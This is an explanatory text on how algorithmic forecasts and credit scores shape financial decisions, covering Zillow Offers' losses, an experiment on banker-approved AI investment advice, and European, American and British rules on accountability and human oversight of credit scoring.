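A wrong forecast does little harm in a test, but it can lose a company a lot of money when it guides an investment. Zillow, an American property website, spent billions of dollars on houses that it forecast it could resell at a profit, and it closed that business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021 after heavy losses. People decided how many houses to buy and how far to trust the forecasts, so the algorithm alone does not explain the closure. That autumn, a field experiment at a German savings bank tested what changes when a banker has the final say over an AI system's investment advice.

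### How Zillow Offers bought houses

Zillow Offers made homeowners quick cash offers, renovated the houses it bought and put them up for sale. Companies that do this are called iBuyers. They earn the difference between the purchase and sale prices, less their costs, so every offer depends on a forecast of what the house will sell for. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it had to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead.

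*Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), a court order in a lawsuit by Zillow's shareholders, summarises their account of how the company set its offers for homes. They say that it at first used both an algorithm and input from specialised pricing analysts. An analyst could in principle correct an offer for something that property records leave out, such as a damp basement.

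The shareholders say this changed when Zillow fell behind its competitors in late 2020 and early 2021. The company had told investors it aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. To catch up, it started a programme called Project Ketchup, which introduced "systemic 'overlays'" to the pricing. Adjustments applied across the system leave less to an analyst's judgement of a particular house. The overlays presumably raised the offers, since the purpose was to buy homes faster. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

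Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes between July and September for more than it now expected to sell them for. The write-down was based on a forecast, since Zillow had not yet sold the houses. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mainly on homes it was still going to buy. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million from July to September, according to Inman (2021).

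RISMedia (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Zillow held about 9,800 homes, with 8,200 under contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the company was offering about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. Zillow also announced that it would cut a quarter of its roughly 8,000 jobs.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

Zillow's shares fell 32% in two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued. They accuse the company's leaders of describing Zillow Offers too positively in the preceding months. The case is about those statements, not about whether the company priced its houses badly.

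In August 2024 a federal court allowed the shareholders to sue as a group. An appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025, writing that Zillow's "earlier statements may have obscured how Zillow's pricing model misfired" (quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Zillow's lawyers replied that the company had disclosed the risks of a new business that simply did not work out. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

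The trial will probably not take place. On 28 October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Zillow (2026) put its cost at $165 million after expected insurance payments. A judge still has to approve the agreement, and if that happens, no jury will decide whether Project Ketchup worked as the shareholders describe.

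### A small error on one house

An iBuyer's profit on each house is small compared with the price, so a slight error in the forecast can turn it into a loss. Suppose the company pays $400,000 for a house and expects to sell it for $420,000. Repairs, interest and selling costs come to $16,000, which leaves an expected profit of $4,000.

| Actual sale price | Compared with the forecast | Profit |
|---|---|---|
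| $420,000 | as forecast | $4,000 |
| $415,800 | 1% lower | −$200 |
| $407,400 | 3% lower | −$8,600 |
| $394,800 | 6% lower | −$21,200 |

The first and last rows are close to what happened to many of Zillow's houses. In a Bank of America sample described by Fortune (2021), Zillow first listed its houses for an average of 5% more than it had paid. Many did not sell, and the company cut their prices by about 6% on average. The bank calculated that Zillow would lose an average of 2% across the sample even if every house sold at its current listing price. The costs in the example are invented, but any realistic figure makes the result worse than one calculated from listing prices alone.

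Errors on individual houses would matter less if they cancelled out. Suppose the forecasts are typically 5% too high or too low, and the error on one house has nothing to do with the error on the next. Across 100 houses of similar value, the average error is typically about 0.5%. But if the forecasts are 5% too high because the whole market has cooled, the average error across 100 houses is still 5%, and buying more houses increases the loss.

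### When sellers know more than the buyer

Errors on individual houses also do not cancel out if owners can tell which offers are too high. An owner knows about the damp basement and the noisy neighbours and can refuse an offer that is too low, so the owners who accept tend to be those offered too much. Economists call this adverse selection. The winner's curse in car lending is a similar problem.

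Suppose a model values 100 houses at $400,000 each, after allowing for the cost of reselling them. It is right on average, but 25 of the houses are worth $380,000 and another 25 are worth $420,000. The buyer offers $395,000 for each house to leave a profit of $5,000. Owners know the true value and will accept up to $10,000 less for a quick sale.

| True value | Houses | Owner's decision | Buyer's profit per house |
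|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 25 | Accept | −$15,000 |
| $400,000 | 50 | Accept | $5,000 |
| $420,000 | 25 | Refuse | none |

The company would have earned $500,000 if every owner had accepted. Instead it buys 75 houses and loses $125,000, although its model is unbiased. A statistician who checked the model against all 100 houses would find nothing wrong with it, because the fault appears only in the houses the company buys.

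A little local knowledge would prevent the loss. If an analyst spotted 10 of the 25 overvalued houses and withdrew those offers, the buyer would avoid $150,000 of losses and end up $25,000 ahead.

To grow in the same example, the buyer has to raise its offer to $410,000 so that the remaining owners will sell. If it cannot tell their houses from the others, it must offer that price for all 100. It then buys every house and loses an average of $10,000 on each, a total of $1 million. The 25 extra houses were worth more than it paid, but it overpaid for the other 75 by a larger total.

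We can't tell how much Zillow lost to well-informed sellers, because the $304 million write-down is a single figure. The timing suggests that they were not the main cause, since owners also knew more than Zillow in the spring of 2021, when it made money on its houses. However, rapidly rising prices could have hidden the problem then.

### Forecast error, growth and local checks

Zillow explained in the letter to shareholders that it had planned for its unit economics, roughly the profit or loss on each house, to stay within 2 percentage points of its target. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* (2021), they swung by about 12 points between the second quarter and the fourth, when the company expected to lose 5% to 7% on each house. It must have made around 5% to 7% on each house in the second quarter. Zillow wrote that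 its forecasts had been wrong "in both directions by much more than we modeled as possible".

This is good evidence of a serious forecasting failure that affected the whole market rather than a few unusual houses. Ali Wolf, chief economist of the housing research company Zonda, said of the wider problem in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) that "COVID broke our models". House prices had stalled and then risen at an unprecedented rate, so there were few comparable periods on which to train a model. Default models failed for a similar reason when economic conditions became different from those in their data.

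How much a company loses on a bad forecast also depends on how many houses it buys. A 6% loss on a $400,000 house is $24,000, which comes to $24 million on 1,000 houses and $240 million on 10,000. Zillow chose to buy quickly, while its competitors Opendoor and Offerpad began to pull back during the summer because they were wary of how hard the market was to predict (Bisnow 2021, citing the Wall Street Journal). They may have forecast prices no better than Zillow did, since pulling back required only that they recognise their forecasts had become less reliable.

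Zillow was also buying houses faster than it could resell them. It sold 3,036 homes from July to September, or about 1,000 a month, while its stated goal was to buy 5,000 a month. At that rate of sale, it would have needed nearly ten months to sell the 9,800 homes it held, far longer than the three to six months its forecasts were meant to cover. The company had already stopped signing new contracts in October because of a backlog of renovations. The backlog made forecasting harder because the market could change while houses waited for work to be done.

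Zillow's push for growth may have been partly a response to earlier offers that were too low. If the model underestimated how fast prices were rising in the spring, Zillow would have lost houses to its competitors and made an unusually large profit on those it did buy. Raising the offers would then have looked like a sensible correction. When the market cooled, the higher offers made overestimating prices more expensive. This reconstruction fits the company's figures and the shareholders' account, but neither proves it.

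If the overlays did raise offers above what the algorithm recommended, Zillow's managers were overriding it for reasons unrelated to any particular house. The American car underwriters whose pay depended on winning loans made a similar mistake. Automation bias better describes Zillow's decision to keep buying on forecasts that had already missed by several percentage points. The spring error had been profitable, and managers can easily mistake that kind of error for a success.

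The loss of local checks has the weakest support of the three explanations, since it depends on allegations that Zillow has not accepted. It could also explain only part of the losses. An analyst who knows a street may spot a damp basement, but is much less likely to foresee that prices will stall across the country. Restoring the analysts' influence would have reduced losses on houses whose sellers knew more than Zillow did, but it would have done little about losses from the stall in prices. A limit on the number of unsold houses would have reduced both kinds of loss.

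The company and its shareholders also had reasons to favour their own accounts. Blaming an unpredictable market would spare the company's managers, while the shareholders had to show that those managers had hidden something. Chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the risk of getting house prices wrong had been greater than he expected. That supports the forecasting explanation, but he was also conceding that people had misjudged how far they could rely on the forecasts.

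### Investment advice with a banker's approval

Zillow's analysts could, at least in principle, know things about a house that the algorithm did not, whereas the people who checked the AI system's advice at the savings bank had exactly the same facts as the system. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* to study whether customers respond differently to advice once a person has approved it.

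The bank, one of the largest savings banks in Germany, was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers used real loans with known outcomes from an online lending platform. They trained a neural network on more than a million past loans, using each loan's amount, length, interest rate and monthly payment, and the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. The network correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of the loans outside its training data. Given one loan that defaulted and one that did not, it would rate the defaulting loan as riskier about 71% of the time.

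For each loan, the AI system placed the risk of default in one of seven classes and recommended investing if that had a better expected return than keeping the money. Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each, choosing a risk class and a recommendation before and after seeing the system's risk class. The researchers withheld the system's recommendation so that bankers would think about the risk instead of copying a yes or no. Correct recommendations could earn them €10 each.

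The bankers moved towards the AI system's assessments but did not always adopt them. Their final risk class differed from the system's by an average of just under one class, and their final recommendation matched its in 70% of cases. They were right about 3 percentage points less often than the system, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). The sample is too small to show that the two were equally accurate, because the result is also compatible with a true difference of as much as 8 points in the system's favour.

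Since the bankers had no extra facts, they could only reweight the ones the model had already used. Grove and Meehl would not have expected this to help. A banker who could telephone the borrower, like the Chinese loan officers who interviewed applicants, might have done better.

### How far customers followed the advice

In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited 137 customers at two branches of the bank. Each customer considered the same ten loans and could invest €100 in each. They decided once without advice and again after receiving it. At least one customer in ten would be paid the real outcome of one randomly chosen decision, which gave customers a reason to take the task seriously. Yang and colleagues left out seven people who gave the same answer every time.

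The researchers randomly assigned the remaining customers to three groups. One group of 45 received the AI system's advice. A second group of 42 received advice and were told it came from a banker working with the system. The third group, of 43, received the same advice as the second, but the researchers described it as the banker's own and did not mention the AI system. For the second and third groups, the researchers used the answer bankers had given most often for each loan.

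The AI system and the bankers each made seven correct recommendations on these ten loans. They differed on only two recommendations, so the bankers must have corrected one of the AI system's mistakes and introduced one of their own. The bankers also chose a different risk class for some loans. The two sets of advice were identical for four of the ten loans.

Those four loans provide the clearest comparison, because customers saw the same recommendation and risk class whether or not a banker was involved. Their final decisions matched the advice 79.2% of the time when it came from a banker working with AI, compared with 68.3% when it came from AI alone. Their own risk estimates were also closer to the advice when a banker was involved. This comparison treats each customer's four decisions as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. However, the difference was also statistically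 significant in an analysis of all ten loans that accounted for correlation between each customer's decisions.

The banker's involvement had a larger effect on riskier loans. Yang and colleagues explain this with a theory from research on persuasion, which holds that people can judge advice by its content or by cues such as who is giving it, and that they rely more on such cues when a decision is uncertain. A customer can judge a safe-looking loan by the borrower's income and the size of the payments. When the facts are less clear, the customer may decide based on the banker's approval of the recommendation.

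Yang and colleagues report that the customers also ended up better off financially because they were more willing to follow the banker's advice. They gained by following decent advice more often, since the advice was no more accurate. The lottery payments give only a rough idea of the amounts, because they cover all three groups and decisions made both before and after the advice. The 20 winners received an average of €107.65, compared with the €100 that someone who never invested would have kept.

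### Information or persuasion

A customer could reasonably think that advice is better if a banker and an AI system have both considered it. If this was the reason, the third group, who were told the advice came from the banker alone, should have followed it less than the group told it came from both. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, although with just over 40 people in each they could have missed a modest one.

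The descriptions of the advisers also differed in other ways that could have affected how customers responded. The first two groups learned how accurate the AI system was, while the third learned instead that the banker had experience and would earn money for good advice. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in which everyone received identical advice and the descriptions were more alike. People again followed the advice more when a human was involved. They did not seem to believe that this advice was more accurate, but they trusted its source more, especially when they were uncertain.

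In this experiment, the banker's approval mainly made the advice more persuasive. On the four identical loans, it could not have added any facts, because the recommendation and risk class were the same without it. Approval would have been a sign that a recommendation was more reliable if the bankers had been good at catching the AI system's errors, but there is no evidence of that in their record.

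This did customers no harm because most of the advice was right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that giving a human the final say can make people more willing to accept algorithmic advice "for better or worse". A simple calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the quality of the advice. Suppose customers follow 68.3% of recommendations when they come from AI alone and 79.2% when a banker is involved, regardless of whether the recommendations are good or bad. Because the only choices are to invest or not, a customer who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision.

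| Share of advice that is right | Correct decisions with AI alone | Correct decisions with a banker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57.3% | 61.7% | +4.4 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |
| 30% | 42.7% | 38.3% | −4.4 points |

The difference is 0.109 × (2*a* − 1), where *a* is the share of advice that is right and 0.109 is the increase in how often customers follow the advice. The first row uses the accuracy in the experiment and shows a gain of less than half a correct decision per customer over ten loans. If the advice were right only 30% of the time, the same approval would reduce correct decisions by the same amount.

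The financial harm could begin at a higher level of accuracy. A customer who wrongly turns down a loan misses some interest, but one who wrongly invests may lose much of the €100. Advice that is right 60% of the time could therefore lose customers money if most of its errors are recommendations to invest. The banker's approval also had the strongest effect for risky loans, where wrong recommendations to invest are probably most common.

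Customers might notice and reject some bad advice, which would make the harm smaller than the table suggests. The field experiment did not include deliberately poor advice, so it did not measure how often customers would reject it. They had little to check the advice against, since they saw the same seven facts as the banker. Homeowners who received an offer from Zillow could turn down a price that was too low because they knew their own houses, but the bank's customers had no comparable knowledge of the borrowers.

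European AI rules require people to oversee certain high-risk systems, partly to protect the public. If customers trust advice more because a banker approved it, a bank could meet such a requirement in form while making poor advice more influential. A bank could make the approval more useful by letting the banker contact borrowers or examine documents the model has not seen. It could also tell customers how often its bankers change the AI system's recommendations and how often those changes are right. For the ten loans in the experiment, it would have reported two changes, one right and one wrong.

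## Who is accountable for a lending decision based on a score

A customer who wants to challenge a bank's refusal may find nobody accepts responsibility for it. The company that calculated the score can reply that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The bank can reply that the score was too low and that it does not know how the company calculated it. European courts have responded by treating the score itself as a decision in some cases. American and British rules put more of the responsibility on the lender.

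### The SCHUFA judgment

PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the leading European case. In July 2018, a woman applied to the German lender TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments. If the score is a chance of repayment, it implies a 14% risk of default, close to the 15% for the firm in the earlier example.

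The woman asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms. It said that the individual factors and their weights were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse accepted this answer. She sued the authority in a Wiesbaden court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

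With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled that producing a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and the calculation was fully automatic. It also affected the applicant significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

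The judges were also concerned that applicants would be left with a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the bank, but banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Under the judgment, the bureau needs an exception to the prohibition whenever a lender relies strongly on its score. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A bureau usually has no loan contract with the applicant, so national law matters most. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law at the time was enough, because it regulated how companies used scores but not how bureaus produced them.

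The bank remains responsible for its decision. The GDPR's introduction lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of an automated decision, so a bank whose software refuses people without human involvement needs an exception under Article 22 too. Having an officer sign the refusal may take the bank's decision outside Article 22, but the bureau's score still falls under it if the officer almost always refuses when the score is low.

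Following a score every time triggers the strictest European duties, even when it is the right decision for the lender. The American car lender in Jansen and colleagues' experiment, for example, would have earned more by always following its model. A bank could try to avoid the strictest duties by having officers override a few scores for the sake of appearances. Those overrides would show that the score was not always decisive, but they would make lending worse if the officers had no information beyond what the score already reflected.

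### Proving that the score decided

The judgment left national courts to determine how strongly a particular lender relied on a score. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the outcome depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about how banks behave. German courts have since disagreed about who has to prove this.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews rulings in which regional courts in Bamberg, Bayreuth and Leipzig sided with consumers. The Bayreuth court presumed that a score lenders pay for has a decisive influence on their decisions, and left SCHUFA to prove otherwise. It awarded the claimant €3,000, and the Bamberg court awarded €1,000. SCHUFA announced it would appeal all three rulings.

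Higher courts have demanded more evidence. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), OLG Nürnberg held that the mere possibility that a score influenced a decision is not enough. A Munich ruling (Gesetze Bayern, 2025) requires claimants to show that the lender's decision in their own case rested entirely or mainly on the score. These courts have a point, since the CJEU did not create a general presumption. German law also requires lenders to consider facts such as income, although there is some dispute over how far this applies to small consumer loans (PayTechLaw).

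The bank's files contain the evidence that would show whether the score determines its decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants whose scores are below its cut-off. It might be following the score, or those applicants might also have low incomes and large debts that would have led to refusal anyway. One way to tell is to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts on either side of the cut-off. If the bank approves 80% of those just above it and 5% of those just below, the score is decisive.

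An applicant with one refusal letter cannot make this comparison. The Bayreuth court's presumption handles this problem better than the higher courts' rule. SCHUFA may not have the bank's records either, but it could at least require its customers to report how they use the scores. A court that wants proof from the applicant could order the bank to disclose its approval rates.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has also adopted the test of whether a profile strongly guides a third party's action (VwGH, 2026). The shared wording does not specify how much evidence an applicant needs.

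### What the applicant can learn about a score

Once Article 22 applies, the applicant has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her included a score that suggested very good credit standing. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

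An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it assigned to each fact about the customer, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check for consistency. The CJEU did not require an explanation this detailed. It held that a complex formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not be concise and intelligible enough.

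The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable method is to state how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. For example, a bureau could tell an applicant that her chance of repayment was 86%, and that without the two credit cards she opened in March it would have been 90%. If the bank's cut-off is 88%, she can see that the cards put her below it.

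Cancelling the cards would not necessarily make her a safer borrower, because the model may use new cards as a sign of money trouble, which would remain. A statement of this kind is more useful for finding errors. If she never opened the cards, she knows which entry to dispute, whereas "equal weighting" gives her nothing to check.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets limited what it could disclose. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. An Austrian provision generally excluded the applicant's right of access when a trade secret was involved, and the CJEU ruled that national law may not do this.

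The Wiesbaden court applied both CJEU rulings when it decided the SCHUFA case in late 2025. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must tell the woman which data it used, why they help to predict repayment and whether her neighbourhood affected the score. It must also rank the factors by influence and explain how changes would have altered the result, but it may keep its formula secret. IHK Saarland, summarising the court's press release, reports that the authority must take action against SCHUFA but can choose how. The decision can be appealed.

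Germany's Federal Court of Justice may narrow such rights to information. Ad Hoc News (2026) reports that at a hearing in June 2026, its judges were inclined to grant full information only where there is an automated decision, and that calculating a score does not necessarily count as one. They scheduled their ruling for 21 October 2026. If they kept to that view and also expected applicants to prove how the bank used the score, applicants could need the information to prove their right to it.

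New legislation should settle part of the dispute. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, says that from November 2026 section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act will provide the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. Where a score is decisive for a contract, the person concerned can give their own account, contest the result and have a human review the decision.

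Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, argued in February that the draft still did not provide legal certainty. It objected particularly to a complete ban on using address data in scores. The previous law had prohibited scores based only on addresses. The complete ban would remove a possible source of unfair treatment, but also some information that may predict repayment. Scoring permitted by a national law can still be challenged, because the CJEU has held that it must satisfy the GDPR's general requirements.

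### Rights to human review and duties of oversight

Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention if a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing of personal data. The assessment does not have to be solely automated, so the right largely does not depend on how decisive a score was. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation, express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

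When a lender refuses a consumer's application after using automated processing, it must also tell the consumer that it did so and how to contest the result. This makes the lender answerable to the applicant even when a loan officer made the original decision. The applicant has a right to a review, but the reviewer can refuse the loan again.

The directive excludes mortgages, most loans above €100,000 and credit for business purposes. A small firm refused because of Dun & Bradstreet's Failure Score therefore gets no review under Article 18. The GDPR may protect a sole trader, whose business data are also personal data, but it does not generally protect a company. The two laws therefore leave out many of the borrowers for whom local knowledge seemed most useful in the studies of small-business credit.

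The EU's AI Act regulates the scoring system as well as the lending decision. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14, which specifically mentions automation bias, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results and disregard or reverse them.

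These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. Until then, the rights under the Consumer Credit Directive will apply without the AI Act's design rules, so a bank will have to offer a review even if the reviewer can see little about how its scoring system reached the result.

Article 14 does not guarantee that the person will use these powers well. When Skitka's team told students they had to verify a flight aid's instructions, the students made as many errors as before. A lender can describe automation bias in training and still have officers who approve whatever the system recommends.

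### A test of human oversight

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Germany and Italy. Half chose whom to lend to, and the other half chose whom to hire.

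The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants. In the lending task, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return. On average, they returned 108. The researchers then trained models to predict who would repay most, using age, education, income and the score from a short interview. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, while the "fair" model did not.

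The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They worked with no model, the fair model or the generic model. The screen showed how the model graded each trait, and the researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Professionals in the lending task earned what one of their chosen applicants repaid.

| Help available | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
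|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The generic model strongly favoured men, and it shifted people's choices towards men despite the warning. The fair model removed the preference for women but did not reduce the bias against Italians. People chose applicants who matched their own stated preferences about as often with a model as without one. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

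The professionals did not follow either model closely. They chose an applicant whose overall grade was two steps higher only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Their results show that a model can cause harm even when people often ignore it, since one such model still turned a preference for women into one for men.

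Frequent overrides are a poor safeguard if they are only weakly related to the system's errors. As in the earlier microloan example, a reviewer can introduce more errors than they correct. A regulator who only counted overrides might think this reviewer was exercising independent judgement.

The experiment also made oversight harder than it should be in a real review. The overseers could not interview anyone or check documents, so they could only reweigh the facts on the screen. They earned more for choosing applicants who performed well, which could conflict with avoiding discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

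In a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, the applicant can explain what the data leave out. The experiments with microloan evaluators suggest that this kind of information can make overrides more useful. However, reviewers will have little reason to change a decision if the bank pays them for avoiding defaults and never tells them which refusals were mistaken.

### American rules for banks' models

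American bank supervisors have mainly treated bad scores as a danger to the bank. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, listed "excessive overrides" among the faults its examiners had found. It told banks to track how overrides performed, use models only for their intended purpose and check regularly that the models still worked.

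Tracking overrides is useful, but it shows repayment outcomes only for applicants the bank approved. Suppose officers approve 30 applicants whom the model would refuse, and 6 of them default. If the model predicted a 25% default rate for this group, the actual rate of 20% suggests that the officers chose the better applicants. The loans still lost money if, as in the earlier example, the break-even default rate is 11.8%. If the officers also refused 35 applicants whom the model would accept, the bank has no repayment record to show whether they were right. It would have to approve a few such applicants at random to find out.

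The Comptroller withdrew that bulletin on 17 April 2026, when the three main federal bank supervisors replaced their 2011 general guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from the use of models. Even an accurate model can carry a high risk if a bank misuses it.

The guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and have enough independence and influence to get it changed. They can do this while a bank is building the model, before its first use, and for as long as the bank relies on it. They might ask whether the data include a recession, or compare predicted default rates with actual ones.

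Effective challenge differs from a loan officer's override because it can change the model. Experts who find that a model predicts a 10% default rate when 18% of borrowers default can have it refitted, which affects every future borrower, whereas an officer who learns of a borrower's signed contract changes one decision. A bank could have excellent model experts and still give its officers no way to correct a borrower's false record.

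The guidance also covers models that banks buy from other companies. American supervisors recommend that a bank learn enough about such a model's design, data and performance to judge it, even if the seller keeps the code secret. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU instead gave applicants a claim against the credit bureau, because lenders usually lack the information. Both approaches may be necessary, because a bank can know that a score works well on average without being able to explain one customer's result.

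The new guidance is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, but under a footnote they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. An examiner therefore has to identify the breach or unsafe practice, rather than just point to a recommended test that the bank skipped. The agencies had already adopted this approach to all guidance in 2021.

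The guidance excludes generative AI, such as the language models that could write credit memos, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. Banks should use their existing risk controls to decide how to manage these systems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, a bank could subject a default model to effective challenge but rely on its own policy for the memo that explains the model's estimate to an officer.

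### Reasons for a refusal

American borrowers get more direct protection from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under its rules, a lender that refuses a consumer must generally notify them within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or tell the consumer how to obtain them. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

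Acceptable reasons for refusing a loan include insufficient income for the amount requested or late payments on earlier debts, but they have to be the reasons the lender actually used. If a lender refused someone because a neural network gave a low score to an unusual combination of income and spending, it cannot pick a reason from a standard form unless that reason describes the combination. A lender that uses a complicated model therefore needs a reliable way to identify what lowered each applicant's score.

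The law also covers business credit, unlike the European right to review. Small firms get almost the same protection as consumers, while firms with annual revenue above $1 million generally must ask for the reasons in writing.

When a lender refuses a consumer because of a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a further notice. It must name the bureau, give any credit score the lender used and explain the right to dispute errors. It must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain the specific reasons for it. The German credit bureau SCHUFA similarly argued that the lender, not the bureau, makes the decision, but the CJEU rejected that argument for cases in which the lender relies strongly on the score.

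American applicants therefore get reasons without having to prove that the score was decisive. But neither Act gives them a general right to have a person at the bank reconsider the decision. They can correct the bureau's records and apply again, though by then they may have lost the car or flat they needed the money for.

### Named managers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom holds senior managers at financial firms accountable for their firm's conduct. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators approve the people who hold the most important posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can penalise that manager if it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post.

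The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, extended this idea to models in May 2024. Banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need should make a senior manager responsible for the whole system for managing model risk. The manager cannot check every score, but has to ensure that someone tests the models, reports failures and has the power to withdraw a bad model.

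Regulators can hold a manager personally accountable for poor oversight of an outside supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main supplier properly, including by examining the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A manager who accepted a credit bureau's accuracy claims without checking them might be held accountable in a similar way if customers suffered as a result.

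Naming an accountable manager makes it harder for people to blame the model or another department. This works less well when different managers control different parts of a decision, such as the model, the officers' sales targets and complaints. The Chinese loan officers did worse when they were behind on approvals, and a manager who oversaw only the model could not have fixed that.

The regime also does little for someone with a single complaint. A wrong refusal does not show that a manager acted unreasonably, and a fine goes to the authorities, not the applicant. The regime is better suited to repeated failures that a competent manager should have noticed.

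### One wrongly refused loan

Suppose a woman in Hamburg applies online for a €5,000 consumer loan in December 2026. The credit bureau's file on her includes an unpaid telephone bill that belongs to someone else with the same name. Because of the bill, the bureau puts her chance of repayment at 86%, when it would otherwise have been 95%. The bank's software refuses everyone below 88%, so it turns her down.

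| | When the bank decides | When she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Have a legal basis for the score and keep accurate data | Explain the score, correct the entry and inform the bank |
| Bank | Tell her about the refusal and the automated processing | Explain its assessment, hear her account and review the decision |
| Loan officer | None, because the software decided | Examine the evidence, with authority to reverse the refusal |

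The bureau's explanation should identify the telephone bill as an important reason for the low score. The bureau cannot refuse to correct the entry on the grounds that the bank made the decision. The bank applied a strict cut-off, which gives her strong evidence that the score was decisive if she can find out about it. She can claim compensation for loss or distress caused by the false record, but she would have to prove the harm.

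The bank must respond to her even while the bureau investigates. Suppose she provides a letter from the telephone company showing that the debtor has a different date of birth. An officer who looks at the 86% again and confirms the refusal has not meaningfully reviewed it. The officer should ask for a corrected score or estimate the risk without the bill. On the terms of the earlier example, a loan at 86% would lose about 1.5 per 100 lent, while one at 95% would gain 4.6.

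The officer owes these duties mainly to the bank, which is legally responsible to the applicant. The bank therefore has to give its officers time to read the evidence and permission to override the software. If a manager who rewards only low default rates must approve every reversal, the right to a review will have little effect.

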